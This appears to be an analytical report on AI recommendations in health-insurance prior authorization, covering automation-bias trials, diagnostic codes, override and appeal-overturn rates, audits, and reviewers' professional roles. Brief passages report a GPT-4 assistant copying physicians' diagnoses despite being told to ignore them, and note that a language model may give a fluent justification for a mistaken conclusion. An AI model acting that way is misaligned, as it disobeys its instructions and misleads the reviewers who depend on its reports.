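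Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because only half of the exposed group's cases contained an error. If the other three cases came out the same in both groups, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a still larger effect on those who did. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one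 group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

An older experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the rating was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. The AI was simulated, but the initial run of correct ratings resembles a reviewer's experience with software that is usually right.

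*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial that found little harm. Pathologists read samples with and without AI, and adopting a wrong prediction turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2 percent. The rate is low partly because the software was wrong only 120 times. As a share of those errors, the harm was 10 percent, still far below what Dratsch and colleagues found. Unlike an insurer's reviewer, who cannot examine the patient, a pathologist can check a prediction against the tissue on the slide.

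Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also found physicians hard to mislead. They showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions, with AI suggestions that were right about 79 percent of the time. The suggestions roughly tripled the physicians' accuracy, and wrong ones had almost no measurable effect on their final answers. But without help, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time, which left little accuracy for wrong suggestions to reduce. The study's comparison with medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, is more convincing.

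Experience with the particular kind of case seems to help clinicians judge independently of the algorithm, both with skin photographs and with mammograms. This somewhat supports Illinois's rule that a clinical peer decide each denial. A cardiologist reviewing a request for spinal surgery may respond to the algorithm's answer more like the medical students than the experts.

### Whether it helps to judge first

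Asking reviewers for a provisional decision before they see the software's answer makes sense only if the order matters. Xu and colleagues tested this by assigning some physicians to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and others to see it from the start. Physicians who saw the suggestion first were more often "deferential," meaning they got none of the cases right on which the AI was wrong. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when a language model explained the suggestion in words. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article on the study's August 2026 publication in *Nature Medicine*, Xu calls deference "particularly strong" among physicians who saw these explanations first.

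The measure is rough because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions, and a physician who would have missed those cases without the algorithm also counts as deferential. Random assignment should spread such physicians evenly between the two groups, so the comparison is still informative. Yet the two orders produced about the same overall accuracy.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear advantage to judging first. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent after seeing it. The trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this three-point gap. On the final diagnosis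 and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

These results are compatible with Xu's. The AI in Everett's trial scored higher alone than physicians did with ordinary references, and nobody had planted errors in it. When the software is usually better than the person, relying on it raises the average score. Judging a case before seeing the software's answer protects against the software's errors, and how much this helps an insurer depends on how common those errors are in the files its reviewers receive. Triage leaves reviewers the harder files, where errors are probably more common.

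Having reviewers answer before they see the algorithm's answer need not add much time. Physicians in Everett's trial took about 11.5 minutes per case when they answered first and 10.5 minutes when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's answer influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the AI had received the physician's answer, even though the researchers had told it to ignore that answer, and 3 percent of the time when it had not received it. An insurer that wants two independent opinions would need to keep the physician's provisional decision out of the software's input, because otherwise the software may repeat it.

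Physicians can abandon an answer they have already committed to after seeing an AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines or textbooks, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 instances where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

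### Explanations, sources and warnings

Software could help reviewers catch its mistakes by showing its reasons. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and their replies corresponded closely to what they did next.

| Situation | Physician found a passage supportive | Physician found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
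| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources helped physicians when the AI was right but seem to have misled them when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage concerned the right disease but didn't establish the answer. An insurer's summary could mislead reviewers in the same way if it claimed that the patient does not qualify and cited a real page of therapy notes. The page would confirm the four weeks of therapy but omit the dragging foot.

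The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers came with convincing sources. A physician already persuaded by the AI may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the sources independently of the answers.

Other kinds of explanation have done no better. In an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for each recommendation did not remove the effect. In Xu's study, physicians gained most when they saw only the suggestion and a confidence score, although the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which would help a reviewer decide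 when to ask a colleague.

Training isn't enough by itself, since every physician in Qazi's first trial had taken the course. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course helped.

Warnings attached to particular answers are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. The recommendations for three cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic light and a numerical rating, supplied by three other language models, beside each recommendation. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show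 whether the overall accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference.

An insurer could add the traffic light cheaply, but it would work best on errors that another model can detect from the same material. If all the models received a summary without the therapist's note, they could all approve the same mistaken denial, and a green light might make the medical director less careful than no light would.

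### How coverage review differs from these experiments

Participants in these trials diagnosed patients or answered exam questions, and the researchers scored them against accepted answers. A medical director decides whether a patient meets a standard, and sometimes whether to make an exception to it. Two careful directors may disagree about the man with four weeks of therapy, so it is harder to tell whether one of them deferred to the software or reached the same conclusion independently. The trials also tested physicians, not the nurses who read most files first.

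Several differences suggest that reviewers could be more vulnerable to the algorithm's influence than Qazi's physicians were. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about three times Cigna's listed time for a prior authorization. They knew they were in a study, and nobody gained from a wrong answer. They worked through six cases in one sitting, while a reviewer sees thousands over the years and may lose the habit of searching a record unaided.

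Other differences point the opposite way. A medical director works with the same policies every day and may learn where the software goes wrong. The treating doctor can call and object. The experiments also used far more errors than a working system is likely to make, which could overstate or understate how often reviewers defer to the software. A physician who catches one planted error has a reason to distrust the next answer, but a reviewer may go weeks without such a reason.

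An insurer could measure how an algorithm's recommendation affects its own medical directors without putting patients at risk. It would take closed files that an expert panel agreed should have been approved, attach a recommendation to deny to a random half of them, and mix all of them into the directors' training exercises. If directors approved 90 percent of the files without the recommendation and 80 percent of those with it, about 200 files in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Repeating the exercise with incorrect recommendations to approve would show whether the software also leads directors to approve care they should question.

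### What a coded label hides

Independent judgment is of little use if the file no longer contains what the reviewer needs. In prior authorization, much of that information can be lost before review, when someone turns a doctor's uncertainty into a diagnosis code. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses an invented patient with chest pain to show how much a code can leave out.

The patient's doctor wants a CT scan of the blood vessels to rule out the dangerous causes. An AI tool estimates the probability of each of five possible diagnoses, and a table gives the chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days with each. The table's last column applies both probabilities to 1,000 such patients.

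| Diagnosis | Probability | 30-day risk with this diagnosis | Deaths or cardiac arrests per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |

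To get the figures in the last column, one multiplies each probability by the risk that goes with it and by 1,000. Their sum gives the patient's overall risk:

0.5 + 0.2 + 27 + 8 + 20 = 55.7 per 1,000, or 5.57 percent.

If the insurer covers the scan when the risk is at least 2 percent, it should approve the request. But if the request carries only the code for the most likely diagnosis, reflux, a rule based on that code would assign the patient a risk of 0.1 percent and deny the scan. The AI tool correctly identified reflux as the most likely cause, but the rule wrongly treated that diagnosis as certain.

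A partial list can be just as misleading. If the request lists only reflux and muscle pain, and the insurer's system rescales their probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the calculated risk is again 0.1 percent. Listing only the three dangerous causes would raise it to about 18 percent. Humpherys and Jones propose that the request also state the total probability of the unlisted conditions. If the insurer knew that this total was 30 percent and that those conditions carried risks between 10 and 50 percent, it could calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1 and 15.1 percent. Even the lower figure is above the threshold, so the insurer could approve the scan without the full list.

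An insurer with the full list could still wrongly deny the scan if it required a dangerous diagnosis to be more likely than not. The three dangerous diagnoses have a combined probability of 30 percent, so the request would fail that test. But few doctors would send someone home with a 4 percent chance of a torn aorta because reflux was more likely.

The numbers are hypothetical, and real ones would be less certain. The calculation is valid only if the tool's probabilities are accurate and the risks in the table fit the patient. Someone with a suspected clot and dangerously low blood pressure, for example, is in more danger than the average person with a clot. A model's probabilities can also be wrong when it is used on a different population. In another of the paper's invented examples, a model rates a breast scan 70 percent likely to be "probably benign." After a correction for a clinic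 that sees more suspicious cases, the same scan is only 28 percent likely to be in that category, and the estimated risk of cancer rises from 2.5 to 4.6 percent. An insurer that used one model for every hospital in its network could get inaccurate probabilities for the same reason.

Most doctors don't write down probabilities for five diagnoses, so an insurer could not immediately apply the method to ordinary requests. But their notes may still say that they want to rule out a clot or a tear. A medical director who receives those notes can see why a patient coded as having reflux needs the scan. With only the code and a recommendation to deny, she would have to suspect that something was missing and phone the doctor.

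## What override rates measure and what they miss

An insurer can easily calculate its override rate, which is the percentage of human-reviewed software recommendations that the reviewers do not follow. If the rate is 2 percent, a critic may conclude that reviewers sign whatever the software proposes, while the vendor may conclude that its product is nearly always right. Either conclusion could be correct, because the rate depends on both the software's accuracy and the reviewers' judgment.

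### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, and f the chance that she reverses a right one. Overrides include both the errors she corrects and the right answers she spoils:

override rate = es + (1 − e)f

After the review, the errors that remain are the wrong recommendations she accepted and the right ones she reversed:

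remaining error = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Suppose two medical directors, Dr. Ruiz and Dr. Kemp, each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong (e = 0.20). Ruiz reverses 40 percent of the wrong ones and 2.5 percent of the right ones (s = 0.40, f = 0.025). Kemp reverses 10 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones (s = 0.10, f = 0.10).

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Ruiz | Kemp |
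|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the doctor caught it | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong, and the doctor accepted it | 120 | 180 |
| Right, but the doctor reversed it | 20 | 80 |
| Right, and the doctor accepted it | 780 | 720 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Remaining error | 14% | 26% |

Ruiz cut the number of errors from 200 to 140, but Kemp raised it from 200 to 260, a difference that override rates alone would not reveal. The insurer would have made fewer mistakes by following the software without Kemp.

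A clinician's review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. For Ruiz that share is 80 percent, and for Kemp it is 20 percent. An insurer could measure this share by rereading the overridden files, but it would still miss the 120 wrong recommendations that Ruiz accepted, which are among the 900 files where she agreed with the software.

Low override rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of its errors and reverses 0.2 percent of its correct recommendations. The override rate is about 2 percent, and 0.4 percent of final decisions are wrong. If the software is instead wrong 20 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches only 8 percent of its errors and reverses 0.5 percent of its correct recommendations, the override rate is still 2 percent, but 18.8 percent of final decisions are wrong.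 A falling rate is no easier to interpret, since the vendor may have improved the software or the reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations.

The rate also combines overrides that approve care with overrides that deny it. If software recommends approving 900 requests and denying 100, the override rate is 5 percent whether reviewers approve 50 of the recommended denials or deny 50 of the recommended approvals. Insurers would need to report the two kinds of override separately. In an approve-or-escalate system, it isn't obvious whether a nurse who approves an escalated request has overridden anything, because the software only referred it for human review.

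An insurer can also change the rate by changing what it counts. If reviewers override 30 of the 300 recommendations they see, the rate is 10 percent. If the insurer counts 700 automatic approvals that nobody read as well, it can report a rate of 3 percent.

### What happens when the rate becomes a target

Suppose a manager tells Ruiz to keep her overrides to 5 percent. Even if she stopped reversing correct recommendations, she would still override the 80 wrong ones she catches per 1,000, or 8 percent. To meet the target, she would have to let 30 of those errors stand, which would leave 150 errors per 1,000 recommendations, up from 140 before the target.

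Reviewers can't correct more decisions than they override, so the final error rate is at least the software's error rate minus the override rate. If the software is wrong 20 percent of the time and the insurer caps overrides at 1 percent, at least 19 percent of decisions will be wrong, however good the reviewers are. The 1 percent target reported at naviHealth applied to days of care, but limiting how far staff may depart from a forecast creates the same problem.

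A minimum override rate would cause a different problem, because it could force reviewers to reverse correct recommendations. Suppose that, to prevent rubber-stamping, a regulator required reviewers to override at least 10 percent of recommendations from software that was wrong 2 percent of the time. Reviewers who caught all 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations would still have to reverse 80 correct ones to comply. That would make 8 percent of decisions wrong, four times the software's own error rate. Reviewers could also meet the minimum with trivial changes, such as approving 18 days of care when the software recommended 17.

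The rate is more useful for choosing whose files to reread. If colleagues override 5 percent of recommendations on similar files, a doctor has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of going 200 files without an override by luck. That doctor may be careless, or the colleagues may be reversing correct recommendations, as Kemp does. A manager can find out which by reading the files.

### No published rate for prior authorization

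No insurer appears to have published an override rate for prior authorization. Nobody can calculate one from the figures that insurers began publishing in March 2026, because those figures don't show whether a person or a program made each decision. More generally, Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* reports that there is little concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance.

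The closest published figure is the 6 percent disagreement rate between Anterior's software and nurses. But Selvaraj and colleagues counted every disagreement as the software's error, which assumes that nurses catch every software mistake and make none themselves (s = 1 and f = 0).

### Faulty scores at a child abuse hotline

Some evidence that working staff can catch an algorithm's errors comes from child welfare. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help staff at its child abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. It used government records, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate the risk that someone would report the children again or that the county would remove them from their home. Staff saw a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, they also saw the label "mandatory screen-in" and needed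 a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of real values, so staff had seen some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen and the decisions staff had made through December 2017.

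Staff investigated 66 percent of the calls labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labeled mandatory because of the fault. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those scored too low and about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

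Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 58 percent of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterward, they investigated 71 percent, so they had not simply ignored the tool.

Staff overrode 43 percent of the wrong mandatory labels, so s in the formula was 0.43 for this kind of error. They overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels, so f was below 0.34. Unless more than about 40 percent of the labels were wrong, most overrides went against correctly calculated labels. Those overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because a caller's account can give good reasons not to investigate a family with a high score. The study defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data. Social workers did not visit the families whose calls staff screened out, so nobody knows how many children at risk the staff missed.

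De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff caught the errors. Staff could still use the original records and the caller's account, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave them only a score, not a summary that might have discouraged them from checking the records. A medical director who reads a compiled report in four minutes has few of these advantages, although a call to the treating doctor can supply information the software never had. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Insurers may face the same problem when they hire nurses who have never reviewed a file without software.

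Reviewers may catch errors in one direction more reliably than the other. The hotline staff were better at spotting scores that were too low, though among the highest scores they also spotted some that were too high. In a study of Maryland courts cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses. Reviewers at an insurer might likewise catch most wrongful approvals but few wrongful denials.

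The Allegheny data are now almost nine years old, and the tool showed staff only a number and a label. Later experiments with language models have been less reassuring. In Qazi's 2025 trial, for example, planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled even trained physicians. Written advice includes reasons to accept it, which may make its errors harder to catch than errors in a score.

### Why overturn rates are no substitute

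Without override rates, critics of insurers often cite overturn rates, the share of appealed denials that insurers or outside reviewers reverse. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that appeals partly or fully reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that patients and doctors contested that year. This figure excludes denials that no one appealed, so it doesn't show that four in five of all denials are wrong.

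Suppose an insurer issues 100 denials, patients appeal 10 of them, and the insurer reverses 8. If every appeal reached the right answer, 8 denials were wrong and 2 were right. Nobody has checked the other 90. If all 90 were right, 8 percent of the denials were wrong, and if all 90 were wrong, the figure is 98 percent. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share v of their appeals, the wrongful share of all denials lies between

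av and 1 − a(1 − v).

In June 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* also covers inpatient rehabilitation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the appeal rates for all three kinds of facility. The last column applies the formula.

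| Denials of | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible wrongful share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The ranges of possible error rates for nursing facility and rehabilitation denials overlap almost completely, even though nursing facility denials have a much higher overturn rate. Narrowing these ranges would require knowing how often unappealed denials were wrong. If 10 percent of unappealed nursing facility denials were wrong, then about 25 percent of all nursing facility denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, the figure rises to 56 percent.

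Even the lower figures work as error rates only if a reversal shows that the first decision was wrong. An appeal often includes documents that the first reviewer never saw, so her decision may have been correct given the file she had. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP said the inspector general had ignored missing documentation and other administrative reasons for denial. Missing documents may excuse the reviewer, but the patient still waited for care. Appeals over nursing facilities took an average of six days, and 17 percent took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

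An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still believes was right. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to grant them.

This might help explain one of the inspector general's findings. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its first reviews may have been very poor, appeals may nearly always have supplied a missing record, or the company may have decided that these cases weren't worth defending. It doesn't seem to concede every appeal about care after a hospital stay, since Becker's Payer Issues doesn't list it among the three insurers that reverse more than 80 percent of appealed rehabilitation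 denials. Money could explain some of the difference, because traditional Medicare pays an average of about $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $16,000 for a nursing facility stay.

None of these explanations reflects well on the company. If it gave in to avoid outside review, whether a patient got care depended largely on whether she appealed. But the 99.7 percent figure can't show how many of the patients who didn't appeal should have received care.

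Insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed denials from naviHealth, which processed half of the nursing facility requests. LeadingAge, an association that represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, takes this as a sign that naviHealth's algorithm is often wrong. However, HHS OIG compared contractors and did not test their software. UnitedHealth says naviHealth stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these requests. The reversal rate for all other appealed denials was also high, at roughly 92 percent if patients appealed about equally often in both groups.

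The denial rate at naviHealth strengthens the evidence against its reviews, whether or not they involved an algorithm. The company denied 14 percent of nursing facility requests, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. If it had denied more because it received weaker requests, one would expect its denials to hold up better on appeal, but they didn't.

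Overturn rates also depend on who hears the appeal. Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* reports that only 3 percent of second-level appeals succeeded. Insurers reverse many of their own denials at the first level, so the second reviewer sees only those the insurer upheld. Who hears the appeal also affects comparisons between insurers. HHS OIG found that insurers' overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent. The insurer at 14 percent may make better first decisions, or it may be less willing to reverse them.

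### What the inspector general found by reading files

To learn about denials that nobody appealed, reviewers have to read the files for a random sample of all denials. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes such a review of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Medical coding experts checked 247 prior authorization denials against Medicare's rules, and a physician read the records if a case depended on medical necessity. If the physician thought the care was necessary, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree before the study counted the care as necessary.

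An estimated 13.3 percent of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). That is about 1,600 denials in one week, or 85,000 a year if every week were the same. AcademyHealth considers this estimate more informative than the overturn rate because it comes from a random sample.

Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrongful denials within three months, when the inspector general requested the files. That fifth included every wrongful denial in the sample that patients or doctors had appealed.

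AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small," according to a commentary co-written by Pandya, and noted that the inspector general had questioned only 33 cases. But a random sample's precision depends mainly on how many files it contains, and hardly at all on how many requests insurers handle. The confidence interval accounts for the sample's size, and even its lower end implies about 1,100 wrongful denials a week. AHIP's objection that all the files came from a single week is stronger, because insurers may behave differently at other times. The sample was also too small to compare one insurer with another.

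A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a wrong denial. In one sampled case, a 91-year-old had leg pain spreading to the hip and lower back, and an insurer refused an MRI because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment. The physicians thought the scan was necessary, and Medicare's national rule did not require the six weeks. Software applying the insurer's criterion correctly would have recommended against approval, and a careful reviewer using the same criterion would have agreed, so there would have been no override to count. At the time, Medicare's guidance did not make clear whether insurers could add such requirements, so HHS OIG could not tell whether all the denials it questioned had broken the rules.

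Some features of the study may have made its estimate too low. It required only one physician to confirm a denial but three to reject it. The files also contained the insurer's reasons, which may have influenced the people checking the files.

The study predates much of the current software and did not identify which denials involved an algorithm. Medicare's annual audits can't update its findings, because auditors read a sample of denials but don't calculate what share was inappropriate. According to LeadingAge, the inspector general plans another in-depth review of sampled files, this time on care after a hospital stay. If that review recorded what the software recommended in each case, it could provide the figures missing from the override formula.

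### Better ways to measure review

The most direct way to get those figures is a blind second review, in which a second clinician judges each request without seeing the software's answer or the reviewer's. The insurer can then compare all three answers. If the second clinician is right, the comparison shows how often the software was wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer caught, and how many of its correct recommendations she reversed. For Ruiz and Kemp, it would produce the counts in the table and show how the two differ.

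Second clinicians make mistakes too, and these matter most when the first decisions are good. Suppose 2 percent of an insurer's decisions are wrong and the second clinician independently misjudges 5 percent of files. The two will disagree on

(0.02 × 0.95) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.068,

or 6.8 percent of files. An insurer that counted every disagreement as an error would overstate its error rate more than threefold. A panel should therefore settle the disagreements, though it won't catch mistakes that both reviewers made. If both overlooked the sentence about the man's dragging foot, the audit would record his denial as correct.

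An insurer can test whether reviewers are paying attention during ordinary work by planting closed files with known answers in their daily queue. Some of these files must carry correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error. If each doctor received 50 wrong recommendations, Ruiz would catch about 20 and Kemp about 5. With 50 cases, the insurer could estimate Ruiz's catch rate only to within about 14 percentage points, but that is precise enough to distinguish the two doctors.

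The insurer would have to ensure that no test decision reached a real patient. The planted errors would also have to resemble the software's real ones. If every test case contained an obvious contradiction, a reviewer could catch every one and still miss a sentence buried in a therapist's note. Since the insurer chooses how many errors to plant, the exercise can't show how often the software is wrong in normal use.

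Finding out how often decisions are wrong requires a random audit of both approvals and denials. Appeals don't catch wrongful approvals, because patients have no reason to contest them, and the inspector general's 2022 study sampled only denials. Automatic approvals need auditing most, since no clinician read those requests. Auditors should sample approvals and denials separately, because if an insurer denies 8 percent of requests, a random sample of 750 will contain only about 60 denials.

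The number of files needed depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin d. For 95 percent confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d².

With an expected error rate of 2 percent and a margin of one percentage point, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 753.

If roughly 2 percent of approvals were wrong, an audit of about 750 would estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. It would find only about 15 errors, too few to show which services or groups of patients they affected. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 3,000 files. Denials need larger samples for the same margin because more of them are likely to be wrong. If the error rate were 13 percent, the inspector general's figure, an auditor would need about 4,300 files to get within one point, or about 480 to get within three.

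An insurer would need a separate sample for each service or software tool it wanted to judge, so auditing ten tools to the same standard would take ten times the work. But a single audit is feasible, because rereading 750 approvals at 20 minutes each takes one reviewer 250 hours, or a little over six weeks.

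## How the change of role affects professional identity and the quality of review

Professional identity is how members of a profession understand their work and what makes them competent and responsible in it. If software changes that understanding among medical directors, it could change which patients get care even when the criteria stay the same. For example, a director who keeps reversing the software's correct recommendations may be bad at the job or may want to show that it still needs a doctor, while one who never reverses any may feel that the decision belongs to the software.

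### Whether reviewers practiced medicine before AI

Insurers' doctors had an uncertain professional status long before AI. In December 1992 John Murphy, medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to approve gallbladder surgery for a patient known in court records as S.B. He had read her records and spoken to both her doctors by phone. Her blood tests were normal and an ultrasound showed no gallstones, so he judged the surgery medically unnecessary. Her surgeon operated anyway. Laboratory reports on the tissue showed that she had needed it, and Blue Cross paid.

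The surgeon complained to the state medical board. Murphy replied that he did not treat patients and did not practice medicine. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled that the board could review his decision. They accepted that he did not practice medicine in the traditional sense, but reasoned that his decision was medical because he had weighed the evidence from two doctors and substituted his own judgment for theirs. The state's supreme court declined to review the ruling in January 1998.

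Some of the work doctors do for insurers does not count as practicing medicine. In another 1997 case, *Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine*, a medical director had built networks of doctors and managed claims after treatment, but had made no coverage decisions before care. The court ruled that the medical board had no authority over this work and said that the administrator's actions mattered, not the title. The American Medical Association's ethics council compared the two cases in a 1999 report that accompanies *Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022). The council concluded that doctors who decide medical necessity are using their professional knowledge and must put patients' interests above their employer's profit. It also accepted that these doctors have obligations to everyone in the plan, so they cannot simply argue for each patient as a treating doctor would.

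Richard Fallon, a Prudential medical director who had refused to approve an oral surgery, raised the same defense when Missouri's medical board tried to question him. According to Medical Economics, he argued that his decisions were not the practice of medicine. In the Supreme Court of Missouri's *State Bd. of Reg. for Healing v. Fallon* (2001), he also argued that ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, overrode the board's authority. KFF Health News' *Missouri High Court Upholds State's Right to Question Doctors about Managed Care* reports that the court sided with the state.

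Blue Cross had joined Murphy in arguing that his decision affected only insurance benefits. Insurers accused of letting software deny care now emphasize that physicians make the decisions. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if a physician's judgment justifies a denial, a medical board has good reason to examine that judgment.

### Judging a file and auditing an output

Murphy formed his own view of S.B.'s case. A medical director who receives a recommendation to deny does a different job, even if the resulting letter is identical.

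| | Judging a file | Auditing an output |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Finding the relevant facts and knowing how the illness behaves | Knowing how the software fails and tracing its answer back to the records |
| Discretion | Deciding whether this patient needs the care | Deciding whether to accept or reject an answer |
| Responsibility | For a view the reviewer formed | For a view the reviewer may only have confirmed |
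| Source of pride | Getting a hard case right or making a justified exception | Catching an error or improving the system |

Auditing can be professional work. The AMA asks medical directors to check that a plan's ways of making decisions are objective, flexible and consistent. A director who tests a model on 500 old files and gets its faults corrected is doing that. A director who accepts or rejects recommendations all day, with no means of changing the model, has lost much of the work of reviewing requests without taking on the work of an auditor.

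Nurses stand to lose something different from physicians, because approvals are the only final decisions a nurse reviewer makes, and an approve-or-escalate system takes over most of them. In Anterior's test, nurses approved 3,104 of 7,166 requests. If the software's approvals had been final, nurses would have read the remaining 4,035 requests and approved 203. Their approval rate would have fallen from 43 percent to 5 percent, and they would have sent physicians nearly every file they opened. They would still need to read charts well, perhaps better than before, but they would rarely have the satisfaction of settling a case.

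Medical directors keep their formal power to approve and deny requests, and they have long checked nurses' work. A director who doubts a nurse's note can ask her what she read and why she reached her conclusion. But a predictive model's output seldom includes reasons, and a language model asked to explain a mistaken conclusion may only produce a fluent justification for it.

Radiologists have had a similar debate about dividing work with AI. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence." Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* summarizes three arrangements that he and the physician Eric Topol suggest: the software can gather background before the doctor interprets the image, draft the report afterward, or handle routine cases alone and leave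 the difficult ones to the doctor. Insurers that automate simple approvals have adopted the third arrangement. Software that recommends denials fits none of them, because it answers the question the clinician is there to decide.

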